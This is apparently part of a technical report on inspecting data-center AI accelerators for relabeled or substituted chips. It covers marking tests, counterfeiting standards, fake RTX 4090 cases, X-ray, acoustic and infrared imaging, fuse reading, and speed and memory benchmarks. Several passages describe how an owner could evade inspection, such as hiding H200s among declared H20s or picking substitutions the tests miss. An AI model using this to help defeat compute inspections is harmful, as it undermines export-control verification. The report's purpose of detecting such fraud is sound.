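| Microscopy of the lettering | Reveals wrong fonts and poor laser work | Works equally well |
| Tape and ink-solvent tests | Designed for ink markings | Useless on etched codes |
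| Solvent and scrape tests for coatings | Reveal a coating and the damage under it | Work only if the forger added a coating |
| Weighing the part | Can reveal a missing or much smaller die | Impractical on a module |
| Measuring dimensions | Reveals a package of the wrong size | Distinguishes die designs, not products of one design |
| Date-code logic | Works | Works equally well |
| Capacitor layout | Rarely applies, since few such packages have visible capacitors | Distinguishes package designs |

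The solvent tests are of little use on a laser-etched code, which is a pattern of shallow pits in the silicon, because a solvent that doesn't affect silicon won't remove a forged code. If a coating does come off, that is strong evidence of fraud, since a maker has no reason to paint a surface that has to conduct heat to a heat sink. The inspector has to clean off all the thermal compound before testing to avoid mistaking its residue for a coating.

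Strong solvents can also damage a working module, because the chemicals that strip a forger's epoxy could also attack the epoxy that fills the gap between the die and the substrate. An inspector should apply them only to a small spot in the middle of the die, well away from its edges. Scraping is riskier still, and a few scratches could make the die's surface harder for the next inspector to read.

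Weighing doesn't reveal a fake die because the package is soldered to the module, so the inspector can weigh only the two together. A GH100 die weighs about 1.5 grams if it is as thick as a standard wafer, and swapping it for a plastic copy would change the module's weight too little to notice.

Die dimensions are more useful but must be measured precisely. The GA100 and GH100 differ in area by only 1.5%. If both were square, their sides would differ by about 0.2 mm, which a caliper can measure but the eye would miss. The inspector would also need the maker's exact length and width for both dies. Even then, the measurement would not distinguish an H100 from an H20, because both use the GH100 die.

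Guin and colleagues treat a heat sink mark on a chip as evidence of earlier use, but every accelerator in a data center has such a mark.

### What the inspection standards require

Electronics buyers mainly use three standards to find counterfeits. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for aerospace and vehicles, publishes AS6081 and AS6171. The Independent Distributors of Electronics Association (IDEA) publishes IDEA-STD-1010.

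AS6081 is for independent distributors, who buy parts on the open market. The current edition is revision A, SAE International's *Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023). An auditors' checklist, SAE International's *Compliance Verification Criterion Standard for AS6081A* (2024), reproduces its requirements, which mostly concern how a distributor runs its business. A distributor must:

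- check purchased parts as the customer requires, and disclose the methods, sample sizes and results when asked
- leave the maker's logo, date code and part number intact unless the customer's contract says otherwise
- keep suspect parts behind physical barriers and never release them for use as they are
- report suspect parts, including to customers who may have received the same parts in the past ten years
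- keep its records for at least ten years.

These clauses contain no fixed list of tests. The previous edition, SAE International's *Fraudulent/Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012), had an appendix of additional detection tests. According to ANSI's *What Is AS6081?*, AS6081A does not certify parts, so a certificate shows only that the distributor follows the procedures.

AS6081A forbids pre-screening, in which a distributor removes defective parts from a lot before anyone draws a sample. The rule would be worth copying into any data-center inspection, because an owner who knows which hall the inspectors will visit can move doubtful modules elsewhere.

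AS6171 covers the testing itself. Its current general document, also a revision A, is SAE International's *Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2018). It applies when a user has decided to accept parts that have no known history back to the maker, and it scales the testing to the risk. In the plan in Tehranipoor's slides, laboratories examine the surface and check the metal finish at every risk level. From the second-lowest level up, they also use X-ray and acoustic imaging and open some of the parts. At the higher levels, they run full functional tests over a range of temperatures. A2LA, a US accreditation body, says laboratories must be accredited for the specific methods they use under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for test laboratories.

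The general document warns that "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic", because confirmation would require an unbroken chain of custody back to the maker. A data-center inspector can't count on one, since the owner has had the chip since delivery and may have altered it. If the inspector finds nothing wrong with a marking, they can conclude only that the examination found no sign of remarking.

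A companion document, AS6171/2A, deals with surfaces. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) lists its six methods:

- A: general visual inspection, sampling and handling
- B: detailed visual inspection, including weighing
- C: testing for remarking
- D: testing for resurfacing
- E: measuring the part's dimensions
- F: examining surface texture with a scanning electron microscope.

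ERAI's *SAE Releases "A" Revision to AS6171 Slash Sheet 2*, from a company that collects reports of counterfeit parts, explains the changes from the first edition. Laboratories now weigh up to 22 parts and set aside any that differs from the average by more than 20%. They also measure dimensions by methods that do not damage the part. (ERAI dates the revision to April 2018, SAE's own page to May 2017.)

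AS6171/2A focuses on parts with metal leads, microcircuits, multi-chip modules and hybrid circuits, and requires additional criteria for other parts. A laboratory could reasonably treat an H100 package as a multi-chip module, but it would probably still have to write its own criteria for what a genuine polished die looks like.

IDEA-STD-1010 covers visual inspection and defines which defects make a part unacceptable. ERAI's *Glossary Index* dates revision B to April 2011. Khan (2021), in *IDEA-STD-1010-C Acceptability of Electronic Components Distributed in the Open Market*, announced a revision C with more on advanced inspection. Khan (2022), by then IDEA's executive director, said the working group was developing guidance for inspectors who have no genuine reference sample, as is usual in data centers. CALCE's *A Introduction to the Upcoming IDEA-STD-1010-C* still called the revision upcoming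 in a program dated Tuesday, June 27, which matches the 2023 calendar. Anyone citing the standard in an inspection agreement should check with IDEA whether revision C has come out, and name the revision that applies.

### The fake RTX 4090 cards

The RTX 4090 is expensive and popular for AI work as well as games, so counterfeiters have a strong motive to fake it. Four reported cases from 2025 and 2026 involve different methods.

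TechSpot reports that in 2025 a technician in China received four RTX 4090 cards for repair and found that three contained dies from the older RTX 3090 or RTX 3080. The older die, GA102, is a convenient substitute because it is close in size to the RTX 4090's AD102 (about 628 mm² versus about 609 mm²). A buyer looking at the die without a reference would be unlikely to notice the difference.

A much better fake reached the US repair shop Northwest Repair in spring 2026. Thubron reports in *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM* that the computer could not detect the card and that the card's memory power supply had a short circuit. The technician, Tony, fed up to 10 amps into the circuit to find the faulty part by its heat, but nothing warmed up. He then saw under a microscope that someone seemed to have removed solder from a tiny pad.

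Further examination showed that someone had ground down the memory chips and etched them with the markings of GDDR6X, the memory in a genuine RTX 4090. They had also polished the GPU die and given it an RTX 4090 code. "To a trained eye such as myself, I missed it," Tony said. The few remaining signs of an older chip included the position of certain dots and the layout of the capacitors around the die. Tony thought only a factory could have done such good work, but Thubron reports no other evidence for that.

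This is the most relevant case for a data-center inspector, because the counterfeiter remarked real silicon. An experienced repairer missed the false code at first and kept looking because the card had a fault. An inspector who only checked the code in a photograph of the die would have accepted the chip. Comparing the capacitors with a photograph of a genuine package would have exposed the remarking in a few minutes.

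The plastic die with the 2030 date code became known in June 2026. A Chinese hardware dealer known as Brother Zhang had bought the card second-hand for 1,500 yuan, about $221. The die had the correct AD102-300-A1 code, but the font was wrong and the two-dimensional code was missing. When Zhang took the card apart, he found that the GPU die was plastic and the memory chips were also fake. He compared the board with photographs of a real one and found capacitors in the wrong places. The forger had glued on most of the parts to fill the space. Almost any of the surface tests would have exposed this card, and the date code was enough by itself because it was in the future.

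Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project*, published later that year, describes a more carefully made dummy examined by a Russian repair specialist known as VIK-off. A customer had bought the circuit board, without its cooler, as a repair project. The forgers had imitated the GPU package, its markings and even the compound around the die, and had soldered the package to the board with a grid of solder balls, as a factory would. The substrate's color, the surface's reflections and some of the lettering looked wrong. VIK-off removed the package and found that the contacts underneath did not look like those of a working processor. The memory chips had convincing markings but appeared to be GDDR6, a slower type than GDDR6X.

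The underside of the package was good evidence, but inspectors can rarely examine it because desoldering a large GPU package takes special equipment and can ruin a genuine one. Here the visible signs were enough to raise suspicion, and an inspector could then have X-rayed the inside without removing anything.

All four reports concern a consumer card. The Supermicro-linked case allegedly involved fake data-center servers, but prosecutors describe false labels on the servers, not false markings on chips. It is unclear from these accounts whether anyone has remarked an H100 or another data-center accelerator. Consumer fakes become public because buyers take broken cards to independent repairers, some of whom publish videos. A data center is more likely to return a faulty module to its supplier, and neither has much reason to publicize a fake.

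Because repairers found these cases, they are a poor guide to how often surface inspection works. Repairers see cards that have failed, so a remarked chip that runs well enough to satisfy its buyer may never reach them. In all three 2026 cases, the seller had passed off a non-functioning card or board. Switching on the sampled modules will expose such fakes without a microscope, as with the dummy servers. A working A100 marked with an H100 code will start normally, so the inspector will need to compare its capacitors or measure its speed.

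## Imaging the package and the silicon inside it

A forger who polishes an A100's die and etches an H100 code on it changes only the surface. The circuits underneath and the wiring below them are still an A100's. Several imaging methods let an inspector see these parts, but they differ in how much detail they show and whether the chip works afterwards.

In the A100 and H100, the GPU die and the memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose dense wiring connects them. The interposer sits on the substrate. The GPU die lies face down, so the bare surface under the heat sink is the back of the silicon, and the circuits are on the side facing the interposer.

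### X-ray images and tomography

To X-ray a module, a technician removes its heat sink, whose thick metal would block the view, and puts the module in a shielded cabinet between an X-ray source and a detector. Copper and solder absorb far more X-rays than silicon does, so the GPU die shows up mainly as a dense field of tiny solder bumps, whose outer rows trace its outline. The image also shows the memory stacks, the capacitors and the wiring in the substrate.

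Guin and colleagues list a wrong or missing die, cracks and broken connections among the defects that X-rays reveal in ordinary chips. One of their examples shows dies of two different sizes in parts from the same lot. A plastic die like the one in the fake RTX 4090 would be obvious in an X-ray because nothing would connect it to the package.

An exposure takes seconds and doesn't destroy the chip. Most of the cost comes from buying the machine and moving modules to it. A machine that can hold a whole module typically costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so inspectors would probably send samples to a laboratory.

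In a flat X-ray image, everything between the source and the detector overlaps, including the module's copper layers and the components on its underside. Tomography avoids this by combining many images taken from different angles into a three-dimensional model that the inspector can view one layer at a time. A scan can take under an hour or most of a day, depending on the detail required. It also delivers a higher dose of radiation than a flat X-ray, which can corrupt some types of memory chip, so the module needs testing before it goes back into service.

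The survey *Computer Vision on X-ray Data in Industrial Production and Security Applications* (2022) describes a project that used tomography to measure the buried connections in advanced chip packages without cutting them open. Deep-learning programs located and measured the components in the three-dimensional images. Accelerators use the same kind of package, so counting their memory stacks or comparing their bumps with those of a reference sample should be feasible.

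A chip's circuits are too small to check with ordinary X-ray equipment. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that X-ray tomography fine enough to check them has so far needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays.

### Acoustic microscopy

An acoustic microscope sends ultrasound into a part and builds an image from the sound the part reflects or transmits. The technician submerges the part in deionized water or isopropyl alcohol, because ultrasound travels poorly through air. For the same reason, a thin air gap inside the part shows up clearly. Guin and colleagues recommend the method for finding cracks, hollow spaces and dies that have come loose from their package. It can also reveal sanding marks and ghost markings on the surface. Lower frequencies penetrate deeper but give a blurrier image.

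Acoustic microscopy is better at finding tampering than at identifying a model. If someone had replaced a die, the new bond might have gaps that a factory bond lacks. But an A100 and an H100 with intact bonds would look much alike, because each would appear as one large rectangle with smaller ones beside it.

The chip normally survives, but the owner may object to soaking an expensive module. A scan takes minutes to perhaps an hour, and someone then has to dry the module thoroughly and test it. Scanning makes sense mainly when an X-ray image or a microscope has already raised doubts about how the die is attached.

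### Infrared photographs through the silicon

Silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared light through, so a suitable camera can photograph a chip's circuits from behind. Huang (2023) developed a cheap way to do this, called IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ), which works while the chip is still on its circuit board. Infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometers enters through the back of the die, reflects off the circuits and returns to a slightly modified ordinary digital camera. An exposure takes seconds and does not harm the chip.

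The wavelength of infrared light limits the detail to about a micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter). That is far too coarse to show the transistors in an H100, but an image should show the die's floor plan: the repeated processor units, the cache, and the memory controllers along the edges. The A100's die has 128 processor units and the H100's has 144, in a different arrangement, so an inspector with a reference image could tell the two apart even if the code on the surface were false.

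CCC, a German hacker association, published slides listing what IRIS requires. The back of the chip must be bare and ideally polished, and the silicon must be lightly doped, meaning it contains few added impurities. The method therefore doesn't work on chips in plastic packages or on the heavily doped silicon that Intel uses, which scatters too much light. According to the slides, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC may also use heavily doped silicon.

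The H100 meets most of these conditions. Its die is bare for cooling and comes from TSMC, whose silicon the slides list as suitable. However, the die may be too thick. *Capabilities of Near-Infrared Imaging for Electronics and Semiconductor Inspection*, from the microscope maker Evident, gives 650 micrometers of silicon as the limit for the company's instruments. A standard wafer for chips like these is about 775 micrometers thick, so unless NVIDIA thins its dies, the image may be dim or blurred. Someone should try the method on a genuine H100 before an inspection agreement relies on it.

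If this imaging works, it adds little effort to reading the markings, since the technician has already removed the heat sink and cleaned the die. If each picture covers one square millimeter and takes five seconds, photographing all 814 mm² of an H100's die would take a little over an hour, and a few well-chosen areas would usually be enough. The camera is cheap by laboratory standards, whereas Huang estimates that a laser-scanning microscope for similar work costs roughly $1 million.

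Infrared images are less useful for checking the die's revision, because a new revision often changes only part of the metal wiring and leaves the floor plan unchanged. The inspector might still find a revision code if the designers drew one into the circuit layout in characters large enough to read.

### Opening the chip

A laboratory has to destroy the chip to see its individual circuits. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) outlines the usual procedure. Technicians take the die out of its package, remove its layers one at a time by polishing or etching, and photograph each layer with a high-resolution instrument such as a scanning electron microscope. They then compare the images with those of a reference chip.

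The best data on how long it takes to image a chip's silicon come from research on hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits added to a chip during manufacture. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) examined four chips from successively finer manufacturing processes. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back until they reached the lowest layer, which contains the transistors, and photographed it with an electron microscope. Photographing only about 1 to 2 mm² of each chip took between 23 and 53 hours.

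The chip with the smallest features in the study was made on a 28-nanometer process, and imaging 0.96 mm² took about 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a whole H100 die. It would actually take longer, because the H100's features are much smaller.

An inspector who only needs to identify a die's design can skip most of this work, because a low-magnification photograph of the exposed circuits shows the floor plan. An infrared photograph may show the same thing without destroying the chip. Destructive imaging is therefore most useful for preparing reference images from a genuine chip or settling a serious dispute over one suspect module.

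### How well software compares the images

In an experiment by Puschner and colleagues, a red team made 40 changes to the design files of the four chips so that the files no longer matched the silicon. A blue team had to find the mismatches by comparing the files with the microscope images. The four designs contained about 3.41 million cells in total. Cells are the small standard circuits from which engineers assemble a digital chip.

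Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. They found all 16 places where a logic cell had replaced filler, and 21 of the 24 where one logic cell had replaced another. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, which also produced 360 of the 517 false alarms. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a method that averages many examples of each cell type to reduce noise. They found every replaced cell and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. The exception was the 65-nanometer chip, where bright spots in the images interfered with their program. They also found pairs of cells that do opposite things but look the same or almost the same from the back of the chip, so even a perfect match between image and design does not prove that two chips behave identically.

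Applying this to an accelerator would be much harder. The 28-nanometer chip produced about 245 false alarms per million cells, and at that rate a design with 100 million cells would produce about 24,500. The inspector would also need NVIDIA's design files, which the company guards closely, and the memory stacks and interposer are separate pieces of silicon with their own designs. Identifying a model is much easier because a GA100 differs from a GH100 across the whole die, so errors on scattered cells would hardly matter.

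Other researchers have trained software on photographs of the outside of chips, which are far cheaper to collect. *FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.17% accuracy, against 83% for an earlier system that used stereo microscope images. The paper mainly addresses how several organizations can train a shared detector without pooling their pictures or letting a malicious participant corrupt it. The researchers started with photographs of 6,387 chips and digitally added scratches, smudges, fading and similar marks to 3,000 of them to simulate counterfeits. The program found 95.11% of these, and 93.25% of the chips it flagged were simulated counterfeits.

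These figures don't reliably show how well the program would do in a real inspection. Nearly half the test pictures were fakes, and the results imply that the program wrongly flagged 6 to 7% of the genuine chips. In a hall of 1,000 modules with ten fakes, it would find nine or ten of the fakes but also flag 60 or more genuine modules. The test fakes were artificial, so the program may have learned to recognize the added marks rather than real remarking.

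The pictures measured only 64 by 64 pixels. If an accelerator package 60 mm wide filled such a picture, each pixel would cover nearly a millimeter, which is too coarse to read the code on the die or see the smaller capacitors. A useful program for accelerators would need sharp images of genuine packages and of actual fakes, but few fakes of this kind are known, and those are consumer cards.

### Die area and memory stacks

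Die area is a poor way to tell NVIDIA's largest dies apart because they are all close to the same size. The equipment that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer cannot expose more than about 858 mm² at once, according to a magazine article on Readly (2024), and designers of top-end chips use nearly all of it. Wccftech gives 815 mm² for the GV100, the die in the V100, and NVIDIA (2022) gives 814 mm² for the GH100, the die in the H100. If both were square, their sides would differ by less than 0.02 mm. An inspector who relied on area could mistake a V100 for an H100, which is two generations newer.

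The B200 is the exception, since anyone can see its two dies once the heat sink is off. NVIDIA had to join two dies because it could not make a single die much bigger.

The number of memory stacks distinguishes a V100, which has four, from an A100 or H100, which has five. It does not distinguish an A100 from an H100, or the 40 GB A100 from the 80 GB version, because all of these have five. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists five stacks for the 80 GB A100 and describes it as a drop-in replacement for the 40 GB one. NVIDIA doubled the capacity of the stacks without adding any.

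For the H20, the count may be very useful. NVIDIA's description of the full GH100 design includes six memory stacks and 60 MB of second-level cache, of which the H100 uses five stacks and 50 MB. The published figures for the H20 fit a chip that uses all six:

- An H100 has 16 GB per stack, and six such stacks hold 96 GB, the H20's capacity.
- An H100 gets 0.67 TB/s from each stack, and six would supply 4.02 TB/s, against 4.0 for the H20.
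- The H20's 60 MB of cache equals that of the full design.

If the stack count is right, which NVIDIA should confirm, an X-ray image can expose an H100 declared as an H20, because the H100 has one fewer memory stack. The owner could not easily add a stack, since that would mean rebuilding the package.

The H200 probably has six memory stacks too. NVIDIA advertises 141 GB, slightly less than the 144 GB that six stacks of the common 24 GB size would hold, while five stacks would need about 28 GB each. An owner who wanted to hide powerful chips among H20s could therefore use H200s, and counting the stacks would not reveal them.

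Inspectors also have to count working memory stacks, not just the blocks beside the die, because a maker may fill an unused position with blank silicon to keep the package flat. A memory stack has columns of fine vertical connections running through it, so a detailed X-ray image should distinguish it from a blank. But if NVIDIA used rejected memory stacks as fillers, they would look like working ones.

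| Models compared | Die area | Circuits in an infrared image | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and H100 | 815 and 814 mm² | Different | 4 and 5 |
| A100 and H100 | 826 and 814 mm² | Different | 5 and 5 |
| H100 and B200 | One die and two dies | Different | 5 and 8 |
| H100 and H20 | Same | Same | 5 and probably 6 |
| H200 and H20 | Same | Same | Probably 6 and 6 |
| H100 and H800 | Same | Same | 5 and 5 |

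The interposer adds little information for telling models apart. Its layout has to match the contacts of the GPU die and the memory, so a GA100 and a GH100 need different interposers, but two products with the same die and the same number of memory stacks can use the same one.

### Products cut from the same die

When NVIDIA disables a processor unit, the unit stays on the die. The SXM version of the H100 has 132 working units and the PCIe version has 114, but both dies contain all 144. An infrared photograph would therefore show the same floor plan, with 144 units, for both versions.

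The H800 is harder still to distinguish from an H100, since the main differences are slower links and much slower 64-bit arithmetic. If NVIDIA made these cuts by changing settings, as seems likely, the link and arithmetic circuits are still on the die and the link wiring is still in the package. X-ray images, acoustic scans and infrared photographs of the two models would then match. The same goes for the A800 and the A100.

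The packages could still differ. NVIDIA could have left some of the H800's link contacts unconnected in the substrate or on the module, and tomography might reveal the missing wires. But NVIDIA would have had to pay for a second substrate or board design, when a fuse can disable the links for almost nothing. An inspectorate should scan one genuine module of each model before ruling the method out.

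Imaging can prove that a supposed H100 has an A100's circuits, regardless of its markings and firmware, but it may not reveal that a chip declared as an H800 is an H100.

### Can an image show the fuses?

If NVIDIA set the difference between an H100 and an H800 with fuses, the evidence must be on the die. Whether an inspector could see it depends on the type of fuse. A laser fuse is a strip of metal that the factory cuts with a laser, and the gap can be large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. An electrical fuse is a much narrower conductor that the factory changes with a pulse of current. In an antifuse, the pulse instead creates a connection through a very thin layer of insulation, leaving almost no visible trace.

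A chip as recent as the H100 is more likely to use electrical fuses or antifuses, both of which are far smaller than the micrometer or so that infrared photography can resolve. An infrared image might show where the fuses are, but not which ones the factory had blown. To read electrical fuses, a laboratory would probably have to open the chip and photograph them with an electron microscope. Antifuses would need a technique that shows electrical differences as well as shapes.

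The fuses occupy a small area, so imaging them would not take years of microscope time, but it would destroy the chip. At an assumed $30,000 per H100, a sample of ten would cost $300,000, plus the laboratory's fee. The inspector would also need a map from NVIDIA showing what each fuse controls in order to interpret the ones and zeros.

Laser methods might one day avoid the destruction. The CCC slides cite *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (Lohrke et al., 2018), in which researchers recovered a secret key by scanning the back of a chip with a laser. They read memory cells, not fuses, and such work needs expensive equipment and access to the chip's power supply. Nobody appears to have published a reading of an NVIDIA accelerator's fuses by any imaging method, so an inspection plan should not rely on imaging to read them.

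### Choosing tests by defect coverage

An inspector who cannot afford every test needs a way to choose between them. Guin, DiMase and Tehranipoor proposed one for the electronics trade. They list the defects that counterfeit parts can have, weight each by how often it occurs, and estimate how likely each test is to find it. The score for a set of tests is its counterfeit defect coverage:

coverage = sum of (weight × chance of detection) ÷ sum of weights × 100%.

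If two tests find the same defect with probabilities p and q, and they fail independently, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The user sets limits on time and money, then picks the set of tests with the highest coverage within those limits.

The following example applies this to a single accelerator. All the numbers are invented.

| Defect | Weight | Microscope | X-ray | Infrared |
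|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing die | 40 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Wrong number of memory stacks | 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| False marking | 30 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Right die, wrong settings | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time | | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Cost | | $100 | $300 | $400 |

Suppose the inspector has three hours and $600 per module. All three tests would take four hours and cost $800, and X-ray with infrared would cost $700. The inspector can therefore use the microscope with either X-ray or infrared.

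With the microscope and X-ray, the chance of finding a wrong die is 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79. The coverage is

(40 × 0.79 + 10 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0) ÷ 100 = 58.6%.

The microscope and infrared together raise the chance of finding a wrong die to 0.93, but they don't check the memory stacks, and coverage is 55.2%. The inspector should therefore choose the microscope and X-ray, though the margin is small enough that slightly different weights would reverse the choice. With a larger budget, the inspector could run all three tests and reach 66.2% coverage.

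The weights are the weakest part of the method when the inspector faces a deliberate cheat. In the parts trade, past reports give some idea of how often each defect occurs, but an owner who knows which tests the inspectors use will choose a substitution that those tests miss, however rare it has been before. In the example, the owner would choose a chip with the right die and the wrong settings, such as an H100 declared as an H800. Even with unlimited time and money, these three tests would reach no more than 80% coverage and would have no chance of catching that owner. Guin, DiMase and Tehranipoor also list the defects that a chosen set of tests does not cover, and this list matters more to an inspector than the coverage percentage.

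## Measuring computing speed, memory and links

An image can show which circuits are on a die, but not how many of them work or how fast they run. A speed test times the module on a fixed amount of work. It takes minutes, does no damage, and catches most weaker substitutes, including some with the right die, such as an H20 declared as an H100.

### Calculating the peak rate

A chip's peak throughput is

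units × operations per clock × clock rate.

Each of the H100's processor units has four tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. In one tick of the chip's clock, a tensor core can multiply 512 pairs of 16-bit numbers and add each product to a running total. Each multiplication and each addition counts as an operation, so a unit does 4 × 512 × 2 = 4,096 operations per tick. The SXM version of the H100 has 132 units, and at 1.83 GHz they do

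132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion = 989 trillion operations per second.

This matches the dense rate derived earlier from NVIDIA's data sheet. The formula also works for the A100, whose units do half as many operations per tick. Multiplying 108 units by 2,048 operations per tick and 1.41 billion ticks per second gives 312 trillion operations per second.

The clock rate varies the most of the three numbers. NVIDIA also lists the H100 at 67 TFLOPS for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which runs outside the tensor cores at 256 operations per unit per tick, and this implies a clock of about 1.98 GHz. The tensor cores would reach 1,070 TFLOPS at that clock, so a reading slightly above 989 TFLOPS would not prove that a chip is a better model than the H100.

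If the H20's 78 units worked like the H100's, the formula would give 585 TFLOPS at 1.83 GHz, but the published figure is 148. The missing units therefore explain only part of the cut. The rest must come from a much slower clock, about 0.46 GHz, or from fewer matrix operations per clock cycle. Resellers commonly list the H20 at 44 TFLOPS of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, several times what a 0.46 GHz clock would allow, so NVIDIA probably reduced the matrix operations per cycle.

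### Why chips run below their peak

A well-written program commonly gets 600 to 800 TFLOPS out of an H100, below its peak of 989. Part of the loss comes from moving data. Multiplying two square matrices with N rows takes about 2N³ operations, but the chip moves only about 3N² numbers to and from memory, so large matrices keep the tensor cores busier than small ones. With N = 32,768, an H100 at its peak rate would need 71 milliseconds for the arithmetic and about 2 for the data.

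Some units also sit idle when the work does not divide evenly among them. If a program splits a job into 132 equal pieces that each fill a unit, all of the H100's units finish together. With 133 pieces, one unit has to do a second piece while the others wait, so the job takes twice as long. This effect is tiny in a large multiplication with thousands of pieces.

The power limit usually reduces speed more. Dense matrix arithmetic can push an SXM H100 to its 700 W limit, and the chip then slows its clock to stay within it. At 1.4 GHz, its peak falls to 757 TFLOPS. Matrices of random values draw more power than matrices of zeros because they make more of the chip's wires switch between 0 and 1, and each switch uses energy. An inspector should therefore test the reference sample and the suspect chip with the same kind of data.

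Chips of the same model also differ in speed. Because of small manufacturing variations, some need more power than others to hold the same clock rate, so they run slower under the same power limit. Hot chips waste more power and slow down further. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha et al., 2022) reports measurements of most of the GPUs in five large US computing centers. Among GPUs of the same model in the same center, performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%. The worst outliers were 1.5 times slower than the median chip. Those GPUs were older than the H100, so an inspectorate would need to measure the variation again for the models it checks.

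### Four tests

An inspector can cover the main specifications with a program that tests matrix multiplication, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the links between chips.

**Matrix multiplication.** The inspector's computer sends the chip two large matrices of random numbers and times how long the chip takes to return their product. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) ran such multiplications on an H100 with matrix dimension N = 32,768. They wanted to detect whether a GPU was busy with undeclared work, but the same measurement can also be used to identify its model.

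The inspector also has to check the answer, because a chip that skips work or uses lower precision can look much faster than it is. An A100 that skipped half the numbers and did the rest with 8-bit integers could reach 1,248 trillion operations per second, more than an H100 doing the full calculation at 16 bits. Repeating the whole multiplication on an ordinary processor would take too long, so Monfared and colleagues used Freivalds' algorithm, a quick check for matrix products. To test whether A × B equals the chip's answer C, the checker picks a random column of numbers r, calculates A × (B × r), and compares the result with C × r. For 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, one round takes about 11,000 times fewer operations than the full product. When r consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong answer passes one round at most half the time and five rounds at most 1 time in 32. The comparison must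 allow for normal rounding errors, but not for the larger ones that 8-bit arithmetic produces.

A program can still take a legitimate shortcut by using Strassen's algorithm, which gets the right product with an eighth fewer multiplications each time it is applied. Applying it once could make an A100 look like a 357 TFLOPS chip, which is far too slow to pass as an H100.

Monfared and colleagues' matrix test is a puzzle in which the chip repeats multiplications until a result meets a condition. The number of attempts depends on luck, and the solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average. Even the average of 100 solving times would have an uncertainty of about 10%. To measure a chip's speed, an inspector should instead time a fixed number of multiplications.

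The inspector should repeat the test with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The H100's tensor cores process them at twice the 16-bit rate, but the A100's have no circuits for them and gain no speed. This comparison works even if poor cooling has slowed the chip, because both speeds are measured on the same chip.

**Memory capacity.** The inspector fills the memory with random data, which the owner cannot compress, and then checks that the data is really on the chip. In the method that Monfared and colleagues tested:

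1. The challenger loads a 60 GB block of random data into the GPU's memory.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the challenger sends some fresh random numbers.
3. The GPU combines them with the stored data in a hash, a calculation that reduces data to a short code. The calculation jumps around the memory unpredictably, so the GPU cannot prepare the answer in advance.
4. The challenger checks both the code and the time it took.

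In 550 measurements on an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's, which made the two cases easy to tell apart. When a language model with 72 billion parameters ran on the same GPU, it pushed some of the data into the host's memory, and the answers again became visibly slower.

Fetching all 60 GB from the host at 64 GB/s, the usual one-way rate of a current PCIe connection, would take about 0.9 seconds. Unless the gap was much larger than 350 milliseconds, each challenge probably read only part of the block. To measure capacity, the inspector should make the program read the whole block.

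Suppose an owner passes off an H100 as an H200, and the inspector has the chip store 130 GB of data. A genuine H200 could read all of it in about 27 milliseconds. The H100 would have to keep at least 50 GB elsewhere, and fetching that over PCIe would take about 780 milliseconds. If the owner's software borrowed memory from a neighboring GPU instead, fetching the data over NVLink would still take about 110 milliseconds.

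To measure memory bandwidth, a program reads a block of memory much larger than the chip's cache and divides the block's size by the time taken. Bandwidth usually varies less between chips than computing throughput does, because the memory has its own clock, which normally stays constant when the processor units slow down.

**Links.** The program copies a block from one module to another and back. A one-way copy between two H100s can reach at most 450 GB/s, half the listed two-way figure.

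### What each model should score

The table shows the shortest possible times, calculated from the specifications of the SXM models. The multiplication uses 16-bit numbers and N = 32,768.

| Model | Multiplication | Gain from 8-bit floating point | Memory capacity | Reading 60 GB | Sending 10 GB to another module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 226 ms | None | 80 GB | 29.4 ms | 33 ms |
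| A800 (80 GB) | 226 ms | None | 80 GB | 29.4 ms | 50 ms |
| H100 | 71 ms | 2 times | 80 GB | 17.9 ms | 22 ms |
| H800 | 71 ms | 2 times | 80 GB | 17.9 ms | 50 ms |
| H20 | 475 ms | 2 times | 96 GB | 15.0 ms | 22 ms |
| H200 | 71 ms | 2 times | 141 GB | 12.5 ms | 22 ms |
| B200 | 31 ms | 2 times | 192 GB | 7.5 ms | 11 ms |

Real times will be longer, and the software will use a little of the memory. The large differences, such as the almost sevenfold gap between an H20 and an H100 in the multiplication, should still be visible.

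### Telling an H100 from an H800

At the precisions used for AI, an H100 and an H800 tested individually should give the same results, however often the inspector repeats the test.

Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers may be an exception. It matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI. Trade specifications list the H800 at about 1 TFLOPS, against 67 for the H100's tensor cores. If NVIDIA confirms those figures, a chip that reaches 50 TFLOPS at 64 bits is not an H800, and 64-bit multiplication would be an easy addition to the test program.

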